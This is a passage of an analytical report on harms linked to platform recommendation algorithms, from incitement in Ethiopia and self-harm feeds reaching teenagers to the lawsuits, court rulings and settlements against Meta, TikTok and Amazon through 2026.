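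Incitement has also led to killing without any ranking system. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could receive a hate radio station in 1994 with villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts caused about 10% of participation in the genocide. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts were common, attacks on refugees in Germany rose most in places with heavy Facebook use, and that this link largely disappeared during internet outages. Their study is evidence that access to Facebook can contribute to violence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking.

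Meta might be able to answer part of the question from its own records. Its staff were able to tell what share of views of Wirathu's video came from recommendations, so they could do the same for the posts about Meareg Amare if the data still exist. That would show how the posts reached people, but not what those people did as a result.

### The lawsuit in Kenya

In December 2022 Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya, where a contractor moderated Facebook posts for much of the region. The other petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty who says false accusations on Facebook made it unsafe for him to go home, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. Amnesty has also joined the case as an interested party, so its report on Ethiopia isn't the work of a neutral observer.

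The petitioners want the court to stop Facebook's algorithms from recommending incitement and to make Meta pay for a victims' fund. Amnesty put the fund at $1.6 billion in 2023, while allAfrica's *Kenya* gives $2.4 billion. The petitioners also allege that Meta discriminated against users in Africa by protecting users in other countries better.

Meta asked the High Court to throw out the case. It argued that it had no employees in Kenya, that its contract with the moderation company had ended in 2023, and that Facebook's terms of service required users to sue in the United States. On April 3, 2025, the judge rejected these arguments in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (Kenya Law, 2025). The judge held that the case was about fundamental rights and not merely a contract, and that a Kenyan court could consider decisions made by moderators in Kenya even if those decisions affected people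 elsewhere.

The judge also referred the case to a panel of at least three judges because it raised new questions of public importance, including whether Facebook's algorithms discriminate between regions. He didn't decide whether the petitioners' allegations were true. His reasoning on jurisdiction relied mainly on the moderators in Nairobi, so the petitioners may find it easier to establish jurisdiction over Facebook's failure to remove posts than over a ranking system designed in California.

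The petitioners have since asked to add new evidence, and Meta opposes the request. Gathimba reported that the High Court would hear the dispute on November 12, 2026. By then the peace agreement that ended the Tigray war had collapsed, and the court had not ruled on Facebook's part in the violence.

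## Harmful recommendations to children and people at risk

Most of the posts at issue in Myanmar and Ethiopia incited hatred of a whole group, but a recommender system can also harm individuals by repeatedly showing distressed users material that most users rarely see. Critics have accused platforms of recommending videos about suicide to teenagers, children's accounts to adults who wanted to abuse children, and a lethal product to people at risk of suicide.

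### How a feed narrows

TikTok's "For You" feed plays one short video after another and records how long the user watches each. Someone may linger on a sad video because they are upset, curious or slow to swipe, but the software treats the extra seconds as interest and offers more videos like it.

In a simplified model, a feed starts with 5% sad videos, and after each batch the software resets the mix in proportion to the time the user spent on each kind. If the user watches every video for the same length of time, the share of sad videos stays at 5%. If the user watches sad videos twice as long as others, the share rises to 9.5% in the second batch and 63% in the sixth. If the user watches them three times as long, the share reaches 59% in the fourth batch.

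People in distress probably watch such videos the longest, so the feeds that narrow fastest tend to belong to the people most at risk. This can happen without the software identifying anyone as depressed. The same can happen when someone with an eating disorder watches dieting videos.

Maëlle, a young French woman interviewed for Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), joined TikTok in early 2021 to swap funny videos with a friend. Other pupils had been bullying her at school. A new song about a singer's dark moments kept appearing in her feed, and the lyrics moved her. Her feed gradually filled with videos about depression and self-harm.

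A real platform can narrow its recommendations more slowly than the model does by mixing in other subjects. TikTok says it does this for topics such as weight loss, sadness and loneliness.

### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. Her inquest took place almost five years later, partly because her family struggled to get records from the platforms. Less than a month before it began, Meta handed over more than 1,200 of the Instagram posts she had engaged with, according to *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022) by Leigh Day, the family's lawyers.

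According to Good Law Project, the inquest heard that Molly had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in the months before her death. Of these, 2,100 (13%) were about depression, self-harm or suicide, or between 11 and 12 a day over six months. The count leaves out posts she only looked at, so she must have seen more.

On September 30, 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly had died by harming herself while she was depressed and online material was making her worse. He found that the platforms' algorithms had produced "binge periods" of this material, some of it "selected and provided without Molly requesting" it, and that it had probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

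Pinterest's head of community operations admitted that his site had not been safe when Molly used it. Meta's head of health and well-being, Elizabeth Lagone, apologised for two posts that broke Instagram's rules, but said that most of what Molly saw was safe and that people should be able to express such feelings. The coroner's independent expert disagreed, saying the material had no benefit and would have made Molly feel more hopeless.

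The inquest is unusually good evidence of exposure because it drew on a real child's records. Its finding on causation is a judgement about what was likely in one person's case. It also doesn't separate the posts that algorithms chose from those Molly looked for. Campaign Asia reported that police told the court Instagram had recommended 476 accounts to her, 34 of which (7%) had sad or depressive content. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity her family founded, says the inquest held platforms "directly responsible" for a child's death. This overstates the finding, because a coroner in England can't decide civil or criminal liability.

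Two weeks later, Walker made six recommendations, including separate platforms for children and adults and a review of the sites' algorithms, according to the BBC's *Molly Russell*.

### Audits with fictitious teenagers

Several groups have since tested whether platforms still recommend such material to teenagers. In the summer of 2025, a researcher for Amnesty International ran three TikTok accounts registered as 13-year-olds in France. The researcher watched videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipped the rest. The team then copied parts of one account's viewing history onto automated accounts to see what TikTok would recommend next.

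The Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025) tested TikTok and Instagram with accounts registered to a 15-year-old British girl. The foundation first trained the accounts by looking up posts under hashtags associated with suicide, self-harm and depression.

The newest audit, *The Looks Trap*, is about boys and "looksmaxxing", an online trend of trying to become more attractive, sometimes by dangerous means. The Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), a nonprofit that had a different name when X sued it, published the audit's main findings in *Protect Kids from Online Harm*. Faisal (2026) reports on the news site Paktechstan that the audit's accounts paused on and liked videos about appearance and fitness, and that the researchers analysed 6,781 recommended posts.

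| Audit | Accounts | Time to first harmful post | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International, run by hand | 3 on TikTok, aged 13 | Suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes on two accounts and within 3 hours on all | Up to half sad or depressive after 15 to 20 minutes |
| Amnesty International, automated | 12 on TikTok, aged 13 | Not reported | At most 21.4% about depression or self-harm |
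| Molly Rose Foundation | TikTok and Instagram, aged 15 | Not reported | 96% (TikTok) and 97% (Instagram Reels) judged likely to be harmful |
| CCDH | 6 on TikTok, aged 13 | 5 minutes for self-harm and 8 for looksmaxxing, each on one account | A quarter broke TikTok's own rules by the second hour |

The highest figures warrant the most caution because the Molly Rose Foundation's accounts had already shown a strong interest in this material. The foundation says it doesn't claim to show what a typical child with such interests would see. It also counted bleak posts that it considered harmful only in large amounts. About 44% of the Instagram videos referred to suicide or self-harm, according to V2 Radio's *TikTok and Instagram accused of targeting teens with suicide and self-harm content*. Meta said it disagreed with the report's claims and its "limited methodology".

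CCDH's times are for the fastest accounts, so they don't show how long an average teenager would take to encounter such posts. CCDH also reports that recommendations of suicide and self-harm content increased 19-fold after the accounts simulated worsening body anxiety. That ratio is hard to interpret without the starting number, because an increase from 1 post to 19 would mean much less than one from 20 to 380.

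In Amnesty's automated test of TikTok, when sad videos made up 4.9% of an account's viewing history, they made up almost 13% of its next recommendations. That share rose to 16% when they made up 7.6% of the history. Control accounts that watched only harmless videos provided a baseline. Watching self-harm videos also led to more of them being recommended, but the effect was weaker. The accounts didn't have to like or comment on videos to get these recommendations. Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked on the analysis, told Northeastern University that they "just watched it."

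The increase from 4.9% to 13% may be less alarming than it sounds. The copied account had skipped most of its other videos, so a system designed to raise watch time could have been expected to recommend even more sad ones. The sample was also small, with only two accounts for each stage of the viewing history. But the test shows that TikTok recommended more sad videos to an account it believed belonged to a 13-year-old.

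The accounts run by hand also provide some evidence of escalation, which most studies of YouTube's political recommendations did not find. Their feeds started with general sadness, and videos about suicide became more common in the third and fourth hours. Amnesty saw no sign that TikTok was breaking up the stream of such videos. Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People’s Mental Health* (2025) had already reported similar results from a 2023 test, in which more than half of a new account's feed was about mental health struggles within 20 minutes. TikTok responded in spring 2025 with a list of well-being measures, most of which had existed during the 2023 test. It did not comment on the new findings before publication.

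Safety features haven't always helped. The Molly Rose Foundation found that both platforms had added a button for rejecting unwanted posts, as UK rules required, but also one for requesting more of the same. Its researchers could press the second button on posts about suicide, and the platforms promised similar posts for the next 30 days. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features* that a broader test of 86 child safety features on those four platforms found more than half broken, hard to find or missing.

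The audits establish exposure but not its effects. Posts about self-harm can help some people, for instance by putting them in touch with others who have recovered. A systematic review cited by the Molly Rose Foundation found both harmful and protective effects, but mostly harmful ones. The foundation acknowledges that the strength of any causal link is still uncertain.

### Suggesting children to adults

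Platforms also recommend accounts to follow, relying heavily on shared connections and on whom similar users follow. If a man follows 20 young gymnasts, the most similar accounts will belong to other young gymnasts. A gymnastics coach would find the same suggestions useful, and the list of accounts the man follows won't show on its own whether he is a coach or a predator.

In May 2025, at its antitrust trial against Meta, the FTC presented an internal Instagram report from June 2019 on "groomers", adults whom the company suspected of approaching children to abuse them. Minors made up 27% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to these adults, compared with 7% of those it recommended to adults in general. Over three months, Instagram recommended about 2 million minors to suspected groomers, and 22% of the recommendations led to a follow request.

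This evidence is strong because it comes from the company's own data and includes a baseline. It doesn't show how many children accepted the requests, or how many of the adults went on to abuse a child. Meta said the trial documents were old and taken out of context.

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta quotes an employee's estimate that Facebook's friend suggestion feature, "People You May Know", had contributed to up to 75% of inappropriate contact between adults and minors. The estimate is weaker evidence because the quotation doesn't show how the employee arrived at it.

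Outside tests have found similar problems. In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an investigation with researchers at Stanford University and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. When test accounts viewed a single Instagram account in a network trading sexual material involving children, Instagram immediately suggested other apparent buyers and sellers. Meta set up a task force and said it had taken down 27 such networks in the previous two years. The test shows that Instagram was connecting suspected offenders with each other, but it does not show how often ordinary users received such suggestions.

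In July 2021, Instagram announced that it would stop suggesting teenagers' accounts to adults who had behaved suspiciously. That measure may have reduced the problem without ending it. US school districts suing Meta cite a 2022 internal audit that allegedly found Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in a single day. A stricter rule could stop Instagram from suggesting minors to adults they don't already know. It would also make it harder for relatives and teachers to find them, but that seems a small drawback.

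In August 2026 a New Mexico judge found that Meta's platforms had contributed to child sexual exploitation, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

### A lethal product on Amazon

Online shops often recommend goods by counting what people view or buy together. This works well for printers and ink. But if few households need a product, a small number of people who buy it for a dangerous purpose can supply much of the data. The shop's system then recommends their other purchases alongside it, without anyone at the company having to choose the pairing.

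Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide in 2020 and 2021 after buying the same toxic chemical on Amazon. According to the ruling in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*, published by FindLaw, their families allege that Amazon recommended other products that would help someone use the chemical for suicide, and emailed reminders to people who had looked at it. They also allege that bereaved parents had been warning the company since 2018, and that it deleted reviews in which relatives described the deaths.

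Two of the four bought one of the related products along with the chemical. This fits the allegation, but they could also have read about the combination elsewhere. Amazon's logs might show whether they saw a recommendation before buying.

A Washington state appeals court had ruled that the families couldn't sue, because a person's decision to end their life broke the chain of causation between the sale and the death. In February 2026 all nine justices of the state's Supreme Court rejected that ruling, Reuters reported. They held that a jury should decide whether Amazon could have foreseen the suicides. Amazon had argued that the product wasn't defective, that its danger was obvious, and that there was no principled way to decide how much misuse should oblige a shop to stop selling something. The last objection is a real difficulty for shops in general, but it is less persuasive if a company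 knew of repeated deaths and kept recommending related products.

The justices had to assume that the families' account was true, so their decision isn't evidence that it is. Amazon disputes the ruling. In March a federal appeals court revived a related suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Must Litigate Case Over Teen Suicide Substance Sales* (2026). Halverson (2026) reports in *WA Supreme Court rules lawsuit against Amazon ‘suicide kits’ can proceed* that families have filed at least ten suits since 2022. Courts elsewhere may disagree with Washington's. In December 2026 Fisher reported for Legal Newsline that Alabama's Supreme Court had barred suits against another company that once sold the chemical.

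### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta has studied how its platforms affect teenagers, but much of the work became public only through leaks and lawsuits. A 2019 slide in the Haugen documents read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The underlying figure covered only teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies, of whom 32% said Instagram made them feel worse and 22% said it made them feel better.

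Meta objected that the surveys weren't designed to measure cause and effect and that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers. It added that body image was the only one of 12 problems that Instagram worsened more often than it helped, according to girls who had the problem. These are fair criticisms of the slide's headline, although teenagers could also underestimate the harm.

The choice of denominator matters even more for suicidal thoughts. Among teenagers who reported them, 6% of Americans and 13% of Britons traced them to Instagram. Meta replied that this was about 1% of everyone surveyed. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but the lower figure isn't reassuring either, since 1% of 20 million teenage users would be 200,000 people.

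Reuters reported in October 2025 on a later internal study, in which Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then examined samples of their Instagram feeds. Posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what Instagram showed to the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using it, and 3.3% of what it showed to the others. The researchers noted that they couldn't tell which came first. A teenager may feel worse because of the posts, or see more of them because of an existing preoccupation. Both could be true if Instagram's feed responds to that preoccupation as TikTok's did in Amnesty's test.

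Unlike surveys, an experiment can separate these explanations. In 2020 Meta ran a study called Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). This account comes from the school districts' filings, which quote Meta's documents. The filings say that Meta then ended the project without publishing the results and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings.

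Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", Fast Company reports. People who believe that Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. The objection has some force, since participants in such a study know they have quit. Some of Meta's own staff rejected it, according to the filings. It also doesn't explain why Meta stopped investigating, because the company could have tested feed changes that users wouldn't notice. Press accounts of the filings don't include the size of the improvements.

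Larger experiments suggest that the effects of social media on mental health may have been small. Guess, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election and compared them with people who did so for only one week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move someone from the middle of the population to just above the 52nd percentile. Participants' expectations could account for part of these improvements.

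These experiments involved adults, and average effects can hide differences between them. Exploratory results suggested that women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect. Deactivation removes messages from friends as well as recommendations, so these experiments can't show how a different feed would affect users.

### Small averages and severe harm

Across hundreds of studies, people who use social media more tend to have slightly lower well-being. Hilbert and colleagues put the typical correlation at about −0.12, so use accounts for only about 1.4% (0.12²) of the variation in well-being. They note that childhood lead exposure has a similar correlation with adult IQ (−0.11), and that governments have regulated lead for decades. A small correlation can therefore matter, but scientists have much better evidence that lead lowers IQ than that social media lowers well-being.

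The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt think social media is a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health. The share of American high school girls who had seriously considered suicide rose from 19% in 2011 to 30% in 2021, a period when smartphones and social media became part of most teenagers' lives. Twenge and Haidt argue that studies understate the harm when they combine girls with boys, or social media with television and games.

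Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, however, reported in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being in surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature* in 2024, argued that the research doesn't support his claim, and that young people who are already struggling may use social media more. The timing of the decline is also weak evidence by itself, because many other things changed in that decade and the last figure dates from the pandemic.

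A study by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin provides better evidence of causation. Facebook spread from one American college to the next between 2004 and 2006, and students' mental health worsened after it arrived at their college. But Facebook had no ranked feed for nearly all of that time. The harm probably came from students comparing themselves with one another, which doesn't require a recommendation algorithm.

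Neither side's averages can rule out severe harm to a few people. Suppose that social media lowers the well-being of 50 teenagers in every 1,000 by a full standard deviation, which is a very large effect, and raises it by 0.05 standard deviations for the other 950. The gains and losses nearly cancel out (47.5 against 50), so the average loss is 0.0025 standard deviations. No realistic study could detect that average, even though one teenager in 20 would be seriously harmed.

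The arithmetic shows only that this is possible, because a tiny effect on everybody could produce the same average. Some evidence suggests that the effects differ from person to person. Ine Beyens and colleagues asked 63 Dutch adolescents several times a day how they felt and what they had been doing online. After browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse, and 44% felt no different. The sample was small, and feeling worse for an hour is much less serious than a crisis.

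A more direct test would focus on the children whose feeds have narrowed the most. A platform could randomly select some of them, limit how many sad or diet-related videos they receive in a row, and compare their well-being with that of the others. TikTok says it already breaks up such clusters, so it may have some of the data needed.

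## How courts have treated recommendation algorithms

When Americans sue a platform over a harmful recommendation, the outcome depends largely on how the court classifies the recommendation. Suppose a video site shows a child a dangerous stunt, and the child copies it and dies. If the recommendation counts as somebody else's content, Section 230 will usually block the lawsuit, because it shields online services from liability for what others post. If it counts as the site's own speech, Section 230 doesn't apply, but the First Amendment limits what a state can do about it. If it counts as the site's conduct, like a carmaker's choice of brakes, neither law offers the site much protection. Different courts have adopted each of these classifications.

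### Two terrorism cases

Islamic State gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google under a federal anti-terrorism law, alleging that YouTube had helped the group by recommending its videos. An appeals court held that Section 230 blocked most of the suit, and the family asked the Supreme Court whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

The Court avoided the question by deciding a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*. An Islamic State gunman had killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people in an Istanbul nightclub on January 1, 2017, and Alassaf's relatives sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the group. In May 2023 the justices unanimously rejected the claim, because the family hadn't shown that the companies knowingly gave substantial help to the attack. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as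 to the nature of the content", since they matched any post with any user likely to view it. The claim in *Gonzalez v. Google* relied on much the same theory, so the Court sent that case back without ruling on Section 230.

*Taamneh* was about liability for aiding terrorism, which requires knowingly helping. Negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care, so the fact that an algorithm is agnostic about content is a much weaker defence. A feed that recommends self-harm videos as readily as cooking videos is agnostic in Justice Thomas's sense, but a bereaved parent's complaint may be that it treats the two alike.

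### Speech or somebody else's content

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered the full range of services the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content rules, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. In a footnote, the Court declined to address feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", leaving open whether ranking by predicted engagement is speech.

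Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to rule against TikTok. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, had died in 2021 after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok put on her "For You" page, and her mother sued. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the court reasoned that if curating a feed is the platform's own expression, then a recommendation is the platform's own speech, and Section 230 protects only speech that comes from others. The court let the suit go ahead without deciding whether TikTok had been negligent. It suggested that its answer on Section 230 might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video.

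Techdirt's *The Third Circuit’s Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) calls the decision "pure poppycock". One weakness is that Kagan had expressly set aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, so *Moody* didn't establish that TikTok's recommendations were speech. Another is that publishers choose what to show people, and Section 230 forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher of others' posts. The statute would protect very little if every expressive choice fell outside it. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) defends this broader reading of Section 230. The best reply to these criticisms is that TikTok not only hosted the video but also sent it to a ten-year-old who hadn't asked for it.

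In February 2025 a different federal appeals court ruled for Meta. The daughter of a man murdered by Dylann Roof in Charleston had sued the company, alleging that Facebook's algorithm radicalised Roof. The court held that sorting and arranging posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 barred the claims. A family in Pennsylvania may therefore be able to bring a federal case that a family in South Carolina can't.

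### The trials of 2026

Plaintiffs can try to avoid this dispute by suing over an app's design instead of particular posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their apps and failed to warn users of the dangers, ABC News reported. The jury awarded $6 million to one plaintiff, Kaley. The trial judge upheld the verdict in June, and both companies have said they will appeal. The finding concerns one person and doesn't show how much recommendations contributed compared with features such as endless scrolling.

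New Mexico also chose its claims to avoid Section 230. According to a presentation by the New Mexico Department of Justice, the state "deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher" and attacked the design of Meta's products. Before the state sued in December 2023, its investigators opened accounts in the names of fictitious children. The state alleged that Meta's platforms showed these accounts sexual material and that adults approached them.

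In the first of the case's two stages, a jury decided whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. It found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used a platform because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had known, so the 75,000 figure isn't a count of injured children.

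At the second stage, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Meta had compared itself to a factory, arguing that a court may stop the pollution but can't close the plant. Biedscheid adopted the comparison in his *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), treating the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. He found on August 6 that Meta had substantially contributed to these harms.

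His finding on mental health relied partly on expert witness Zachary Ward's analysis of a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. Ward estimated that 21% of those aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern wouldn't have had it without social media. He adjusted for other influences the survey measured, but a survey taken at one time can't easily show whether the social media use or the distress came first. The estimate also covers all social media, and American teenagers were more likely to use YouTube or TikTok daily than Instagram. Meta's experts testified that the research doesn't definitively establish causation.

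Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including testimony from doctors and teachers. State law also requires less than scientific proof. A cause must be significantly linked to the harm, but it can act in combination with others. The finding could therefore be legally sound while researchers still disagree about the size of the effect. Meta rejected the ruling and told ABC News that it had been open about the difficulty of removing harmful content.

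### Why the judge left the ranking alone

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, which he cut to five years. He also reduced the amount because other companies shared the blame.

The state also asked for changes to the algorithms, but Biedscheid refused. He called the requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and compared them to putting the factory in receivership. He also said they would "directly alter and limit the manner in which platform content is displayed", and so would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. For similar reasons, he left autoplay and endless scrolling in place. Meta's competitors use the same features and weren't part of the case, so he thought restricting Meta alone could unreasonably damage its business. He thought legislators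 should set rules for the whole industry.

This is in some tension with Biedscheid's earlier ruling that Section 230 didn't protect Meta from the claim because the state was suing over design, not other people's posts. One way to reconcile the two positions is that the nuisance finding rested on many features together, including notifications and like counts, while the requested order would have applied to the ranking itself.

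His objection about vagueness is easier to defend. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, had testified that Meta could aim for educational goals, ask users more often what they value, or measure value over a longer period. Any of these might improve a feed, but a court would struggle to tell whether Meta had done enough. A court could write a more precise order by setting numerical limits, as Meta's housing-ads settlement did for how far an audience could differ from a baseline. For example, it could cap the share of a teenager's recommendations that concern self-harm, though such a cap would still have to overcome the constitutional objection.

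Biedscheid did restrict one kind of recommendation. He found that the greatest danger of sexual exploitation came from algorithms that connected adults with adolescents, and he barred Meta from recommending any minor's account to an adult without an existing connection. Compliance is easy to define because it depends only on whether Instagram suggests such an account.

Biedscheid also limited minors' use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta must hide like counts from minors by default, stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours, and show new young users screens that explain, among other things, how to reset a feed that has become a rabbit hole. It must also keep its Content Library open to researchers, and university boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies. He refused to appoint an independent monitor because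 the state hadn't made clear what the monitor would measure.

The measures cover only children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline to introduce them, according to PBS. The two New Mexico awards total $942 million, about six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at around $60 billion.

### The settlement with the states

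Meta faced a larger case in federal court in Oakland, California, where states accused it of encouraging compulsive use, misleading the public and illegally collecting data from children under 13. Meta tried to use Section 230 to stop the litigation before trial, but on August 10 a federal appeals court refused to hear its appeal at that stage. The court held that the statute can be a defence to liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*).

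Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that the ruling let about 2,400 lawsuits continue without deciding whether Section 230 covers the features at issue. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) argues that services will now have to fight long, expensive cases even when Section 230 eventually protects them. Such litigation is a bigger problem for a small forum than for Meta.

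The trial began on August 18, and Meta settled with most of the states eight days later. Reported totals range from $16.68 billion to $18 billion, partly because the reports counted different agreements. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) gives a maximum of $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. A separate agreement with Texas adds more than $1 billion, bringing the total to about $18 billion. Reuters' *Meta Reaches $16.68 BN Settlement In US* (2026) gives the lowest figure. It describes a settlement of claims by 29 states and may leave out some of the payments.

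All of these totals are maximums. Officials and Meta put the guaranteed amount at between $12.1 billion and $12.7 billion (Gioino, 2026, *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*). Meta will pay the other $5 billion or so only if competitors, including TikTok and YouTube, accept similar limits and make their own payments. The money is spread over ten years, so the guaranteed part comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or 2% of Meta's 2025 profit.

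California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and other accounts of the agreement list these main terms for users under 18:

- A default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift them. If competitors agree to similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
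- No notifications by default at night or during school hours.
- Hidden like counts, and a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- The option of a chronological feed of posts from friends and followed accounts, and of turning off autoplay.
- Age checks, which apply to adult users too.
- An independent auditor with access to Meta's internal data, who reports to the attorneys general.

Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and individuals and school districts can still sue. Most of the terms will last ten years once the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approves the agreement.

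The Virginia Attorney General's office called the changes "more significant and comprehensive than previously ordered by any court". That seems right, since the changes reach far more children than New Mexico's order and set a lower time limit. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the framework "will only work if all our peers join us", because teenagers move between apps. The conditional $5 billion gives the states a financial reason to pursue those other companies.

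Some critics think the agreement restricts users too much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that every adult will have to undergo an age assessment and that Meta will have to collect more data about its users. The agreement limits how often Meta may mistake teenagers for adults (for those aged 16 and 17, the limit is 10% within two years), but it does not limit how often Meta may mistake adults for teenagers. Those adults would face the teenage restrictions unless they appealed successfully.

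EFF also points out that a teenager who wants looser settings must link the account to a parent's, which lets the parent see whom the teenager is messaging. This could be dangerous if the parent is abusive. EFF fears that states could use the agreement to pressure Meta to hide posts about sexuality or abortion.

Others object that Meta can keep ranking by engagement. EPIC, a privacy group, says the system behind the harm "remains substantially intact" because the chronological feed is optional. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, notes that Meta has to remind teenagers about this option only four times a year. New users also get a prompt within ten days of joining, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

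Experience suggests that few users will switch. Platformer reports that only 0.165% of teenagers offered an optional Instagram prompt to take breaks turned it on. A default would probably have a much larger effect, since adults spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram when researchers moved them to a chronological feed in 2020.

### California's law on feeds for minors

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars platforms from giving minors a feed personalised from their past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also sets a default limit of one hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block these provisions, arguing that the First Amendment protects their choice of what to recommend.

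*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law on August 5. He accepted that a decision to remove self-harm posts expresses a value, but he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that the user will watch them, not because its managers approve of cats.

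Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects to a rule that treats blocking a post as speech but not recommending one. Davila's distinction does fit the question Kagan left open in *Moody*, but it's harder to apply to a real feed, because people choose what the software ranks highly. Mark Zuckerberg presented Facebook's 2018 ranking change as a way to favour meaningful interactions, which sounds like a judgement about what is worth seeing. Facebook also had a commercial motive, and courts may have to decide what mix of the two makes a ranking expressive.

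Davila's reasoning also conflicts with *Anderson*. The court in that case let Nylah Anderson's mother sue because it treated TikTok's recommendation as speech, but Davila let California regulate feeds on the ground that they aren't speech. The more firmly platforms claim recommendations as their own speech, the harder it is for them to argue that Section 230 covers those recommendations as someone else's content. Davila decided only whether the companies were likely to win, so his ruling doesn't settle the law.

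### Proof, payment and product changes

| Case | What the plaintiffs established | Payment | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | Negligent design and failure to warn, for one plaintiff | $6 million | None; the award was damages |
| New Mexico jury | Meta misled young users about risks | $375 million | None at that stage |
| New Mexico judge | Meta substantially contributed to a public nuisance | $567 million | Limits on use, notifications and suggesting minors to adults; content ranking unchanged |
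| Settlement with 47 states | No finding, and no admission by Meta | At least $12.1 billion | Stricter time limits; chronological feed optional |
| California ruling | The companies are unlikely to defeat the law | None | Personalised feeds for minors off unless a parent consents |

The largest payment was a settlement with no finding of fault, so its size is poor evidence of how much harm Meta's recommendations did. According to Gioino, Meta had warned that damages in the federal case could exceed $1.4 trillion, which would have given it a strong reason to settle even if it expected to win.

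The only measure in the table that turns off personalised ranking by default came from a legislature. Legislators can set a rule for every platform, which addresses Biedscheid's concern about singling out Meta, but their rules still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

No appeals court appears to have ruled on the Los Angeles or New Mexico judgments by early December 2026. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $25 billion, but that case was about false statements on data privacy, not recommendations, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

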